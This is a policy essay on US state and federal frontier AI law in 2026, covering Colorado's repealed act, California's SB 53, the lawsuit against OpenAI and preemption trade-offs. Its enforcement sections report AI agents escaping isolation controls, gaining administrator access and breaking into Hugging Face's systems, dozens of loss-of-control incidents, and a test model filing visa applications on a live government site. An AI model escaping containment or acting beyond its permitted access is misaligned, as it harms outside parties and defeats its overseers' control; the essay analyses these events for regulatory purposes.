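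The sponsor of Colorado's AI law, Robert Rodriguez, had worked with a Connecticut senator on identical bills, hoping other states would follow. Connecticut's governor threatened a veto just before Colorado's final votes, and Colorado went ahead alone. Virginia's governor vetoed a similar bill in 2025, and Texas legislators narrowed theirs substantially. According to Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* (2026), technology companies warned that the law would drive business away from Colorado.

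Colorado's act matters for frontier AI because Governor Jared Polis signed a duty of reasonable care, which Newsom and Hochul refused to accept in frontier bills. But R Street Institute's *Colorado Opens Door to an AI Patchwork as Congress Procrastinates* quotes a signing statement in which Polis asked legislators to amend the act and Congress to "limit and preempt" the states' varied requirements. The act was due to take effect in February 2026, but legislators postponed it to June 2026 and then replaced it in May 2026.

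The replacement has no duty of reasonable care, mandatory impact assessments or risk-management programs, according to Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act* (2026). According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), businesses must still tell people when an automated system materially influences an important decision about them and explain an unfavorable result within 30 days. People can correct wrong data and, where commercially reasonable, ask a human to reconsider. Rodriguez, who also sponsored the replacement, told CBS News that he had been "maybe a little bit ahead of" his time (*Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*, 2026).

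The new law is due to take effect on January 1, 2027, but the state may be unable to enforce it at first. In an April order in xAI's lawsuit, the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado (2026) barred the attorney general from pursuing violations of either the old act or its replacement until the court rules on xAI's request to block the law. The attorney general also cannot pursue violations that occur up to 14 days after that ruling. Davis Wright Tremaine expected xAI to file its request by June 11, while McDermott's *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor's enforcement blocked* says the company can wait until the state has adopted final rules. McDermott's reading fits later events better, since Mills's *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (2026) reports that enforcement was still suspended in October.

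Those rules could expand duties slightly again. The attorney general's August draft would create more work for businesses than the statute suggests, according to Seyfarth's *Colorado Releases Proposed Rules for Its AI and Chatbot Safety Laws* (2026). At an October hearing, consumer groups asked for stronger rules. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked for another twelve months to comply (Crenshaw, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, 2026). Colorado's legislators exchanged a broad duty of care for more specific requirements, but they had not turned against AI regulation in general, since they passed a separate chatbot safety law in the same session.

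| | Vehicle emissions | Consumer privacy | Colorado's AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What spread to other states | California's exact standards | Mostly weaker laws | Almost nothing |
| Duties in the leading state | Grew for about 50 years | Grew | Shrank before taking effect |
| Who could tighten the rules | A specialized agency | A specialized agency and voters | Legislators and, within limits, the attorney general |
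| Action by Congress | Override in 1967 with a waiver for California; three waivers repealed in 2025 | No override | No override |

Colorado's experience also shows the danger of a long delay between signing and enforcement. Opponents had nearly two years to seek changes before any company had built a compliance program or any resident had used the law. Illinois has a similar delay, since its audits do not begin until 2028.

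### When Congress overrides the states

Fu and Phillips-Robins conclude that Congress is most likely to act when conflicting state laws have begun to multiply but are not yet well established, and when industry fears many state rules more than one federal rule. Carmakers had that fear in the 1960s, as did food manufacturers in the late 1980s, who lobbied for national nutrition labels as state bills accumulated. Congress wrote strict labeling rules and let states enforce them but not change them.

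A single strict state law is sometimes enough to prompt federal preemption. In 2014, Vermont passed a law requiring labels on genetically modified food. Less than a month after the law took effect, President Obama signed a federal law that barred such state requirements and set a much weaker national one. No other state had a labeling law in force, though about half had proposals pending. Vermont's position was weak because experts broadly agreed that these foods posed no additional risk. Experts have no such consensus about frontier AI, so a strict state law would be easier to defend on its merits. Still, Congress moved quickly against a rule that affected a national industry, and a California limit on AI research would also affect one.

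In *AI Federalism*, Bullock (2025) emphasizes that governments divided authority over earlier technologies gradually. Cities first regulated electric power, and states began to take over in 1907. After courts struck down state rules on interstate sales, Congress gave a federal agency authority over wholesale sales between states in 1935 and left retail sales to the states. Bullock argues that nobody could have designed this division when electricity was new, so Congress should override only narrow kinds of state AI law, and only after deciding on its own rules. He thinks even a three-year override may be too long, because ChatGPT had not been released three years before he wrote.

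His argument favors leaving states free to experiment, but he also thinks the federal government should ideally be the main regulator of frontier development. On this view, a strict state law may be most useful as a trial for a federal one. California's emissions limits were such a trial, and California kept its special authority because it had acted before Congress did.

### How well the comparisons fit frontier AI

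The small number of frontier developers makes strong state rules more likely in one respect. Colorado's act gave many kinds of business a reason to oppose it because it covered ordinary employers, lenders and hospitals. The heaviest frontier duties cover only a handful of large companies, which legislators can't easily portray as struggling startups. Having so few companies to monitor also makes monitoring easier. But each company has a lot at stake and can afford to lobby in every state capital, as Olson's theory would predict.

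California has more to lose from regulating frontier AI than it had from regulating car emissions. The large carmakers had their headquarters in Michigan, so Californians got cleaner air while much of the cost fell elsewhere. With frontier AI, California would restrict some of its own most valuable companies. Other states have less to lose in that way, but also less market power.

Harm that crosses borders also weakens a state's incentive to regulate. Smog harmed California's own voters, but a pandemic or large cyberattack enabled by a frontier model would harm people everywhere, and only about one in nine Americans lives in California. Even if the state's residents paid the whole cost of a strict rule, most of the benefit would go to people who can't vote there. Economists would usually assign such a problem to the federal government. Federal inaction makes state rules more valuable to the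 country, but it doesn't give a state's own voters a larger share of the benefit.

Rapid AI development is another problem for rules that legislators must write themselves. California could tighten emissions limits in steps because an agency studied the technology continuously and carmakers had years to prepare. Frontier models change within months, so a standard of conduct would probably need a regulator able to update it, and no state has given a regulator that power.

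## Enforcement of the state laws in force

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, a year before New York's law and two years before Illinois's audits begin, so what little enforcement record exists is mostly California's. The state does not appear to have collected any penalty under SB 53 in its first eleven months. Its most important action against a frontier developer, a November lawsuit over the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July, cites two older laws that were not written for AI.

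### How much the state can see

Anyone can check whether a large developer has published a safety framework. Judging the contents is harder because SB 53 sets no standards for them, as a California Assembly analysis noted in 2025. Outsiders also mostly can't tell whether a company keeps its commitments. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2025) predicted that the state would have to rely on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, describes the law more favorably, as letting companies design their own precautions and empowering government bodies to check their claims. The state receives incident reports and confidential summaries of the risks from internal use, but SB 53 gives no agency the job of regularly comparing what companies do with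 what they promised. The case against OpenAI followed the company's own public announcement of the breach.

Whistleblowers are a weaker source of information than they might have been, because late amendments to SB 53 narrowed who qualifies for protection (Winshell, 2025, *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*). The law protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer with other duties who notices a broken commitment would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

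Nobody outside the government can count the incident reports, because the California Legislature exempted them from the state's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, must start publishing anonymized annual summaries in 2027. A total of zero would be hard to interpret, since it could mean that nothing serious happened or that the law's definition of an incident excludes most serious events.

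### Did SB 53 require a report on the Hugging Face breach?

SB 53 lists four kinds of "critical safety incident". The table applies each to the breach, using the statutory wording in AGORA's copy.

| Event a developer must report | Hugging Face breach |
|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, "that results in death or bodily injury" | No, because there was no reported injury |
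| "Harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk" | Almost certainly not. An unsupervised cyberattack is one of the listed routes to catastrophe, but the known harm was far below the statute's threshold |
| "Loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury" | No. OpenAI lost control of its models, but there was no reported injury |
| A model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring | Arguable |

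The breach would count as the fourth kind only if it met three conditions. One is that the model used "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. OpenAI said its models used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability to enter Hugging Face's servers, but using stolen credentials deceives the company that accepts them, which here was Hugging Face, not OpenAI. The models also got past the controls meant to isolate them from the internet. Whether that involved deceiving OpenAI or only exploiting a technical flaw depends on details of the escape.

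The deception must also happen "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI was running a cybersecurity evaluation, which is designed to elicit hacking but presumably not deception of OpenAI itself, so this exclusion probably doesn't apply. Finally, the event must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". There is a good argument that it did, because hundreds of agents attacked another company for days before OpenAI found out. But the statute gives no way to measure an increase in risk, and OpenAI could respond that an intrusion aimed at getting the answers to a test is far from causing mass casualties.

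California officials said the breach did not meet the threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. The Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan says it is unclear whether the breach did. The officials' reading is more natural, though a lawyer could use the fourth category to argue that the breach met the threshold. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that Wiener, who wrote the law, considered the outcome a mistake. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature first passed would have come closer to covering the breach.

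GovAI reports that OpenAI did notify European Union authorities, so it could evidently prepare a report for a regulator where the law called for one. In California, companies decide how, when and what to report, as *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) observes of the sector generally. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) says that between May and August an Anthropic model under test filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website after a practice form failed to load. SB 53 probably did not require a report because nobody was hurt, but Anthropic told the federal government voluntarily.

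A wider definition would be easy to write, and few people now seem to oppose one. *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026) reported that OpenAI itself asked in August for SB 53 to "be amended to expand safeguards". But a wider definition would not have produced an early warning in July, because OpenAI has said that it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. The victim could have alerted the state first, because the Office of Emergency Services must also take reports from the public, according to the Future of Privacy Forum.

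### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation of the breach in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena on September 30, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued on November 16, less than four months after OpenAI disclosed the attack, which is quick for a case of this complexity.

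Bonta argues in the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that the attack on Hugging Face was "entirely foreseeable". He alleges that OpenAI deliberately removed safeguards from experimental models it knew to be dangerous, tested them in a flawed environment, and for several weeks ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. He also alleges that agents gained administrator-level access to some of OpenAI's own critical systems. About 700 agents took part in the attack, which lasted two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

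OpenAI acknowledged in an August 26 report that its models had bypassed isolation controls and compromised its own research infrastructure and Hugging Face's systems. The dispute is over what OpenAI knew beforehand and what it told people. Bonta claims that the company assured customers and the public that its test environments were secure and constantly monitored, while failing to follow its own internal policies. No court has yet tested these allegations.

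Xinhua reports that OpenAI told the Attorney General's office it had lost control of agents in more than 80 other incidents during testing, though it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. The state learned the larger figure through an investigation, after ten months of mandatory incident reporting. Some of the incidents may have been trivial, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell how many if, as Bonta alleges, the company refused to give details of all of them. He says it answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen communications.

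OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit singles out one company for a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with the Attorney General. His point about being singled out has some merit, since models from Anthropic, Meta and Google also broke into outside systems. But it doesn't answer the claim that OpenAI misled its customers, which depends on what OpenAI itself promised.

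Bonta wants court orders that would make OpenAI stop the alleged practices and remove the danger. He also seeks restitution, the surrender of any resulting profits, and penalties of up to $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants. The penalties would total up to $400,000 if a court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation by each defendant, but they could be enormous if it counted every customer who relied on a misleading statement. The orders matter more, because a judge who told OpenAI how to isolate and monitor its tests would be imposing a standard of conduct that no legislature has enacted, though on only one company.

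### Does the case rest on SB 53?

The complaint's title page cites California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the civil code's provision on public nuisances, which are interferences with rights that a community shares. It does not cite SB 53. SB 53 could still enter the case, because a plaintiff can use a breach of almost any other law to prove an "unlawful" practice under the Unfair Competition Law. But the allegations of deception and danger could succeed without SB 53.

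Bonta had good reasons to use general law rather than SB 53. California officials had already said that the breach fell outside SB 53's reporting duty. The statute forbids false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and penalizes developers that violate their published frameworks, but much of what happened in July may not fit its narrow definition of catastrophe. SB 53 also provides for civil penalties, whereas Bonta mainly wants to change how OpenAI works.

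The choice affects what would survive preemption. If Congress displaced only state laws that specifically regulate AI models, SB 53 would be displaced but the two general laws would not. A broader clause could also block the lawsuit. The 1978 airline law displaced state laws "relating to" rates, routes and services, and the Supreme Court held in *Morales v. Trans World Airlines* (1992) that this stopped state attorneys general from using general consumer protection law against misleading fare advertisements. Three years later, in *American Airlines v. Wolens*, the Court let customers sue an airline for breaking its own contract terms. Under a similarly broad AI clause, OpenAI's customers might still be able to enforce contractual promises about security, but the Attorney General could not sue over deceptive promises.

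General law is also a poor replacement for SB 53. It usually applies after something has gone wrong, and a deception claim requires proof that a statement was false. A company that no longer had to publish a framework could protect itself from such claims by promising less.

Bonta also has a source of influence over OpenAI that he lacks over competitors such as Google and Meta, because a nonprofit founded OpenAI and California's attorney general supervises charitable assets. In October 2025, after investigating the company's restructuring for a year and a half, he secured concessions that he said would ensure "safety will be prioritized" and keep OpenAI in California, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025).

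### Could states run stronger mandates?

According to Carnegie, the existing law already leaves officials to work out which companies it covers, how detailed a framework must be, and which incident reports need urgent attention. Identifying the companies takes work because California has no register of frontier developers and the amount of computing used to train a model is often secret. The work of sorting reports would grow quickly under a wider definition of an incident. OpenAI alone could have filed more than 80 reports this year under such a definition, and officials would have had to pick out the few that mattered.

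The state has started to hire for this work. Hirst and Hossain report in *California continues to lead on AI with new legislation and enforcement steps* that Bonta announced plans to recruit an AI expert and "investigative technologists". Eight of his lawyers appear on the OpenAI complaint. Less is known about the budget and staff of the Office of Emergency Services. One of *Trust but Verify*'s writers has since joined that office. Another has joined Anthropic, and one of the report's advisers has joined OpenAI, which suggests that the state is competing with these companies for staff.

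Newsom wants to give these offices much more to do. On September 18 he told state agencies to speed up California's two new audit laws and gave a group of experts two months to recommend changes, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom issues executive order to accelerate independent oversight* (2026). The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) presents the resulting proposals, which include baseline safety standards set by the state, independent testing throughout training and deployment, emergency shutdown orders, and power to cap recursive self-improvement. This is a marked change for Newsom, who vetoed SB 1047, although he leaves office in January and will not have to sign or carry out any of the proposals.

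States can feasibly enforce audit requirements like Illinois's, since they mainly have to read the reports and sue companies that ignore their duties. Officials with little expertise could easily accept a poor audit, but California's two audit laws should make that less likely if the agencies implement them on time.

Embedded evaluators would take longer to put in place. To station three at each of five companies, a state would need fifteen people who understand frontier models, have no stake in the companies and will accept the state's terms, plus staff to supervise them. That is a small number for bank supervision, and fees on developers could pay for it, as they will for New York's new office. A state could plausibly build such a program in two or three years, but it would need more staff than it is known to have now.

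Emergency orders need fewer people but much better information. An official deciding whether to shut down a model would have hours to judge an event that the developer might not understand. In July, the developer didn't know about such an event for days.

States do not yet seem able to enforce limits on training. To enforce a cap on self-improvement, officials would need to know continuously how each company divides its computing power. Bonta says his office could not get a full list of past incidents from one company in the nearly seven weeks between the subpoena and the lawsuit. A law requiring monthly reports on computing use would work better than a subpoena to a company that expects to be sued, but the state would still need engineers who could check the numbers.

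## What state authority is worth in a trade for a federal standard

The federal government has more money, staff and legal authority than any state, so a federal frontier law could do things that California's emergency services office cannot. Most 2026 federal proposals would take away some state authority in return. Whether that is a good trade depends on what the federal law would require, which state laws it would displace, and for how long. The proposals differ on all three.

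### The federal proposals of 2026

In March the White House renewed its call for preemption in a National AI Policy Framework (Office of Sen. Chris Murphy, *Murphy, Schatz Introduce Legislation to Reverse Trump's State AI Law Moratorium*). The first legislative text for a federal framework came from Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican (MultiState, *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026)). A summary from the Office of Sen. Marsha Blackburn lists duties close to California's, plus regular reports to the Department of Homeland Security. The text would bar states from regulating how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

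Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, offered more in June. Their discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, would also have required large developers to hire licensed private evaluators to judge whether their precautions were good enough. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, would have overseen the evaluators. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from Trahan's office, puts CAISI's proposed budget at $100 million a year, up from $15 million.

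The two sponsors then spent seven weeks collecting objections, narrowed the preemption clause, and in July introduced the frontier parts as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (Capitol Releases). In September, Senate negotiators were drafting a third version. According to a Reuters report relayed by Stan, the negotiators were the majority leader John Thune, Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, and they were still arguing over who would run the safety tests. Anthropic circulated its own draft in October, and House plans in November would have kept stronger state laws in place.

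| | Great American AI Act (June) | FRONTIER Act (July) | Senate draft (September) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties | Publish and follow a framework, report incidents, undergo audits | Same, with federal minimum requirements for frameworks | Design models with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks |
| Outside judgment of the risk | Licensed evaluators | Licensed evaluators, for the largest developers | Under negotiation |
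| Power to stop a model | No | Temporary emergency orders | Power to block a release |
| State laws displaced | Laws "specifically regulating" AI model development | Frontier rules on transparency, audits and incident reports | State AI laws, details unpublished |
| Duration of preemption | Three years | No end date in the sponsors' summary | Unpublished |
| Status | Never introduced in that form | In committee when last reported, in September | No published text |

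The FRONTIER Act deserves the most attention because it has a full text and would go further than any enacted state law. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, developers would have to report any loss of control and any unauthorized access to model weights, even if no one was hurt. The Hugging Face breach, which California officials thought fell outside SB 53, would probably have had to be reported. Penalties could reach $1 million per day for each violation, whereas California's maximum is $1 million per violation.

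*The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) would place its heaviest duties on companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over 36 months. Each company's evaluator would report at least every six months on whether the company had reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's benefits to outweigh it. The company would have 14 days to say what it would fix, and the evaluator would then give an opinion on whether the fixes were adequate. But the penalties listed in the evaluation section are for failing to hire an evaluator, give it access or file the required responses. A company that did all of this and left the risk too high would not face them, so this is still a third-level duty, although a demanding one.

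Emergency orders would be a fifth-level power. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and renewal would require a new finding. The threshold is high because the bill defines catastrophic risk much as the state laws do, and a breach like the one in July might not have met it.

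In return, states could not impose new substantive obligations on developers about catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and verification, or incident reporting. These correspond to the first three levels of obligation, the ones states have managed to enact. The list doesn't clearly include a state standard of conduct or a state emergency order. A developer would certainly argue that such rules obstruct the federal system, and a court might agree.

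None of this is close to becoming law in the current Congress. The House sent the FRONTIER Act to two committees on July 23 (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). House committees advanced 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

### What the midterms changed

In November Democrats won both chambers of Congress, taking at least seven Republican Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts (Franzen, *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*, 2026). They take control in January 2027. *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (Axios, 2026) predicted in June that after such a win, legislation would be based on the party's own framework and not necessarily on Trahan's bipartisan deal.

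Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, expects a bill stronger than the FRONTIER Act to pass in the first months of 2027, with narrower preemption and mandatory testing and approval of the most powerful models. He reasons that Democrats could end up with 56 senators and would then need only four Republicans to reach 60 votes. He also argues that members of Congress now have less reason to fear industry super PACs.

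The president is the weak point in this forecast. *How Democrats' midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI* (Revell, 2026) notes that Trump keeps his veto. Overriding it takes two-thirds of each chamber, and even on Hashim's high estimates, Democrats would be 11 senators and 29 representatives short. Hashim thinks Trump might sign a strong bill, but Trump has asked for preemption for more than a year and would presumably want some of it in return. The election therefore probably improved the terms of a trade but did not remove the need for one.

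Congress may also do nothing. The journalist Casey Newton recalled that the outcry over social media after 2016 never led to meaningful regulation from Congress, according to a summary of his column in Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026). Democrats also won several governorships, and Bracy expects more activity in the states (*Democratic midterm wins set stage for tougher tech and AI scrutiny*, 2026).

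### Does waiting bring a better deal?

Writing before the midterms, Leicht argues that safety advocates and the industry's most committed opponents of regulation should make a deal while both still have influence, with broad preemption in exchange for narrow but strong safety rules. He thinks both camps will lose influence because he expects voters to care more about jobs and children. Groups that work on those issues, he argues, have little reason to defend frontier clauses when a bill needs one more vote.

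Leicht also thought that copying SB 53 into federal law, a main part of a proposal by the policy analyst Dean Ball, would not be enough in return for giving up state authority. He wanted at least fairly hands-off testing before release, or some regulation of the developers themselves.

The events of 2026 are the best reply to him. The offers improved during the year, from a rough equivalent of SB 53 in Blackburn's bill to licensed evaluators in June, emergency orders in July and a duty of care in September. Anyone who had accepted the first offer would have given up state authority for a weaker federal standard than later offers included. Public anger about jobs and data centers did not push frontier safety off the agenda either, because the models' behavior kept it there. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, one of the FRONTIER Act's co-sponsors sought to add rules on containing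 models (Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*).

Leicht could fairly answer that none of these better offers has become law. He had worried about lost time as well as the politics, and a year is a long time in AI development. His argument about the available terms is now weaker, but his argument about the harm from delay is still reasonable.

### What a federal regulator could add

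The legal scholars Kevin Frazier and Alan Rozenshtein, along with Ball, have argued for federal rules in place of state ones. Salib (2025) describes their case, but disagrees with it, in *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand*. The three objected that state bills used vague terms, that state officials had too few resources to enforce such technical rules, and that compliance might burden smaller developers most. Ball and Rozenshtein added that one state's view of acceptable risk may not represent the country's.

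Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, replied that most of these objections apply to nearly any law, since every statute has some vague terms and every regulator has a limited budget. He argued that rejecting a decent state bill makes sense only if a better federal one is likely, and in June 2025 he saw no sign of one. He also expected states to copy a well-drafted law instead of inventing incompatible ones, and they largely did.

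His argument was strong when he made it, but it now supports either side. The three state laws already exist, while the FRONTIER Act is still a bill. But if Congress passed it and the president were ready to sign, the federal law would be a certain gain, while stronger state laws would be speculative.

The point about resources has held up best, and Bullock (2026) develops it in detail in *Congress Should Do Something*. He thinks AI might have extremely serious national security implications within ten years, possibly within two, and that serious regulation may then be needed. In his view, only the federal government could realistically do that work, and expertise takes a long time to build. An early federal law would therefore be useful even if its first rules were mild.

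He also explains why the same wording can have more effect in a federal statute. Elon Musk's xAI complies with SB 53 by publishing a bare-bones framework, and California has no realistic way to demand a better one. Under the June draft, the Commerce Department could have set a minimum quality for frameworks. In Illinois, developers will choose and pay their own auditors, so auditors may compete by being lenient. A federal agency that licensed auditors could revoke the licenses of lenient ones.

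Americans for Responsible Innovation objected to SB 53 as a federal standard because officials would know too little to enforce it. Federal rules and licensed evaluators would partly answer that objection by giving officials better information, but this is a reason to add powers to SB 53 rather than copy it unchanged. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, the group acknowledged progress but complained that whistleblowers still had no way to report violations.

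All of this assumes that federal officials want to use their powers. Bullock points out that the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, has generally been skeptical of AI safety concerns. Public Citizen's *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children* (2026) argues more broadly that the bill would leave oversight to a government that has repeatedly failed to protect people from AI. The House sponsors answer that state attorneys general could enforce the federal rules too. That helps, but under the FRONTIER Act a state could not sue over a violation while the U.S. Attorney General was suing over it, and a pending state case would have to stop. A federal official who wanted to protect a company could therefore block state suits by filing a weak case.

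### The price of the June draft

Bullock called the June draft the best federal framework yet proposed but concluded that it would do more harm than good as written, because its preemption clause was too broad. The clause uses the phrase "specifically regulating", which appears in no existing federal preemption statute. He expects courts to ask what a state law does in practice, as the Supreme Court did in *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), when it held that a ban on selling certain meat in effect regulated slaughterhouses. On that reading, the draft would have preempted parts of Texas's AI law, including its ban on developing systems intended to produce child sexual abuse material, and perhaps some states' rules on chatbots for children.

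He worries more about losing future laws. He expects states to pass laws between 2027 and 2029 that would have been politically unrealistic in 2026. States have found it much easier than Congress to pass AI laws, so he fears a deal could lock in a 2026 framework indefinitely.

One reply is that preemption would last only three years, though Congress could extend it. A better reply is that Bullock himself describes the states as too weak to administer ambitious laws, so he can't value future state laws as if they would be fully carried out. If Illinois cannot run a demanding audit program for companies based elsewhere, a more ambitious state law may also achieve less than its text requires. Stronger state laws could still be useful for putting pressure on Congress, or in California, which has more staff and can recruit near the companies.

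He thought swapping state frontier laws one for one for robust federal equivalents would be "a very reasonable compromise", and he warned that doing nothing would also cause harm. In June the administration used export controls to cut foreigners off from Anthropic's Fable 5, which in practice meant withdrawing it from the public. He expects officials to keep improvising like this if there is no statute. The FRONTIER Act would partly address both concerns. Its preemption is narrower, and federal officials could restrict a model for imminent catastrophic risk only through the act's emergency orders. Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that promotes AI auditing, had doubts about the June draft but called the July bill the strongest AI safety proposal so far (Capitol Releases).

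### The four parts of state authority

A trade is easier to evaluate if we separate what states would give up: their existing laws, the chance of passing stronger ones, bargaining power over Congress, and the ability to sue under general law.

The enacted state laws are the easiest to value because anyone can read them. A decent trade would also preserve much of their value. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) found that the June draft borrowed heavily from the California, New York and Illinois laws. If a federal law requires the same published framework as California's, the public loses little when California's requirement ends.

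The most disputed part of state authority's value is the chance that states will pass stronger laws. That chance is worth the probability that a law passes multiplied by its benefit, and laws with larger benefits tend to be less likely to pass. For example, a state is more likely to pass another audit law than a limit on training, but the limit would change more if it worked.

States have bargaining power because developers and their allies in Congress want one national standard, and will accept more federal duties to get it if they expect states to keep adding their own. In June more than 200 state legislators, almost evenly split between the parties, wrote to Congress demanding that it remove preemption from the draft. The sponsors narrowed the clause the next month, although many other groups had objected too. A state that never trades this power gets nothing for it except the laws it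 passes in the meantime, so its bargaining value lies in the chance of a later deal better than the one on offer.

The House proposals would mostly preserve the fourth part. Both keep generally applicable laws in force, so California's lawsuit against OpenAI could probably continue. The FRONTIER Act makes one significant exception, barring people harmed in a catastrophe from suing a licensed evaluator under state law. Their only federal claim would require proof of willful misconduct. The Senate draft's effect on the fourth part is unknown.

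### An illustrative calculation

A trade is worth accepting if

F > E + pV + L

where F is the value of the federal law, E the value of the enacted state laws it displaces, p the probability that a state would otherwise enact a stronger law, V the added value of that law, and L the value of the bargaining power lost. Enforcement under general law would be a fifth term, but it is set to zero here because the House bills mostly preserve it.

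Nobody has measured these quantities. The inputs below are assumptions, chosen to show how the answer behaves:

- E = 10. The enacted state laws are worth 10 units over the next ten years, spread evenly.
- V = 40. A law with a standard of conduct or a power to halt development would add four times as much.
- L = 5.
- F = 30. This stands for a permanent federal law like the FRONTIER Act, compared with having no frontier law at all.

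If the probability of a stronger state law is 10%, states give up 19 units (10 + 4 + 5) for a federal law worth 30, so the trade is good. The other cases work the same way.

| Probability of a stronger state law | Permanent trade | Preemption and federal duties both end after three years | A disaster would often prompt both states and Congress to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 19 | 5.7 | 17 |
| 30% | 27 | 8.1 | 21 |
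| 60% | 39 | 11.7 | 27 |
| Federal gain to compare | 30 | 9 | 30 |

The permanent trade is worthwhile if states have a 10% or 30% chance of passing something stronger, but not if they have a 60% chance. The break-even probability is (30 − 10 − 5) ÷ 40, or 37.5%. If better enforcement made a federal copy of SB 53 worth 12 units, trading for it would be a loss even if states had no chance of passing anything stronger, because the enacted laws and bargaining power they would give up are worth 15.

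Limiting preemption to three years does not change the answer if the federal duties expire at the same time, which DLA Piper points out was true of the June draft's transparency and audit sections. The federal duties and the loss of state authority would both last three years instead of ten, so each is worth 30% of its former value and the comparison comes out the same. States could not have put a stronger law into force in the first year anyway, but they would need about a year to pass one after preemption ended, so they would still lose roughly three years.

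Delays in setting up the federal system make a short trade worse. The FRONTIER Act gives officials 180 days to write rules, and the largest developers would have up to a year after the first evaluator is licensed to hire one. If a three-year law produced nothing during its first 18 months of setup, its value would fall from 9 to 4.5, which is too little even at 10%. This assumption is too harsh, since developers could start publishing documents sooner. The states would do far better if only preemption expired after three years, because they would get their authority back and the federal duties would stay.

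The table's last column accounts for disasters. In many of the situations where a state would pass a much stronger law, a model has already done serious harm, and Congress would be under the same pressure to act. Suppose two-thirds of the chance of a stronger state law comes from such situations, and the state law would then add only 10 units because Congress would act too. The average value of a stronger state law then falls from 40 units to 20, and the trade becomes good at all three probabilities.

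This adjustment is easy to overdo. It assumes that Congress would act quickly after a disaster, but by early December Congress had passed no frontier law after the summer's incidents, which were serious but not disastrous. A member of Congress could also argue that an existing federal law had already dealt with the problem. On the other hand, a federal agency with two years of experience would respond to a disaster much better than one that Congress had just created.

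The gain from a federal standard is at least as uncertain as the probability that states would enact substantive mandates. If there were an even chance that an uninterested administration would reduce the FRONTIER Act's value from 30 units to 12, its expected value would be 21, and the permanent trade would be worthwhile only if the probability of state mandates were 10%.

Negotiators have more control over the scope of preemption. Suppose a federal law displaced state rules on disclosure and audits but clearly left standards of conduct and emergency powers to the states. States could still pass the most valuable future laws, and V might fall from 40 to 15, the value of a stronger audit law. Across the three probabilities, states would then give up between 16.5 and 24 units, always less than the 30 they would gain. If the federal law were only a floor, as in the November House plans, states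 would keep all their stronger laws and lose only the bargaining power that comes from industry's wish for a single standard.
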